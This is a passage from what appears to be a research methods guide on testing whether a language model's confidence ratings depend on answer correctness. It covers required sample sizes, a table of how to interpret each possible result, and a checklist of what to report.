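| 2 points | 2,270 | 2,480 |
| 3 points | 1,010 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 360 | 400 |
| 10 points | 90 | 100 |

These numbers apply to each group of questions separately, so a researcher interested in a contrast of three points needs about 1,100 questions the model got wrong and 1,100 it got right. The last column assumes that the true contrast is exactly zero. If it is three points, showing that it is below five takes about 1,790 questions instead of 400, because three points is closer to the limit than zero is. Researchers can run a small pilot to replace the figure of 34 with one for the actual model and prompt.

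### What each result would mean

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Re-supplying the original answer changes confidence | The procedure has a fault that needs fixing first |
| The contrast stays small even when a passage states the answer | The confidence question may be too insensitive to test anything |
| The contrast is large in both groups, even after adjusting for likelihood and source | Confidence depends on correctness, or on something that closely accompanies it |
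| The contrast is large only where the model was right, and remains after subtracting its preference for its own answer | Confidence probably reflects correctness where the model knows the answer |
| The contrast disappears after adjusting for likelihood | The test can't separate knowledge of the truth from a preference for likely answers |
| The contrast is negligible, but the model's own answers score much higher | Confidence depends on whether the answer is the model's own, with little effect of truth |
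| The contrast and the preference for its own answers are both negligible | Confidence barely depends on which believable answer the model rates |
| The contrast is clearly negative | The model may have false beliefs, or the dataset may have wrong labels |
| The interval includes both zero and contrasts large enough to matter | The experiment is too small to decide |

To allow for ignorance, the researcher should also report the contrast separately for questions that pass the knowledge checks described earlier.

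A report of the experiment should include:

- the model version, the full prompts, and whether reasoning was on. In Kaplan's tests, a model's behavior changed steadily with harmful training when reasoning was off, but hardly changed with it on until the training data was 90% harmful.
- the number of questions in each group, and any the researcher removed.
- the source and exact wording of every substitute, with its length and token probability.
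- mean confidence for every version, before any subtraction.
- the contrast for each group, with its interval, the limit for a negligible effect, and the result with and without likelihood.
- how often the correct answer scored higher, lower or the same. In Kim and Kang's data, it scored lower than the wrong answer in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%, which the average of +5.6 points doesn't reveal.
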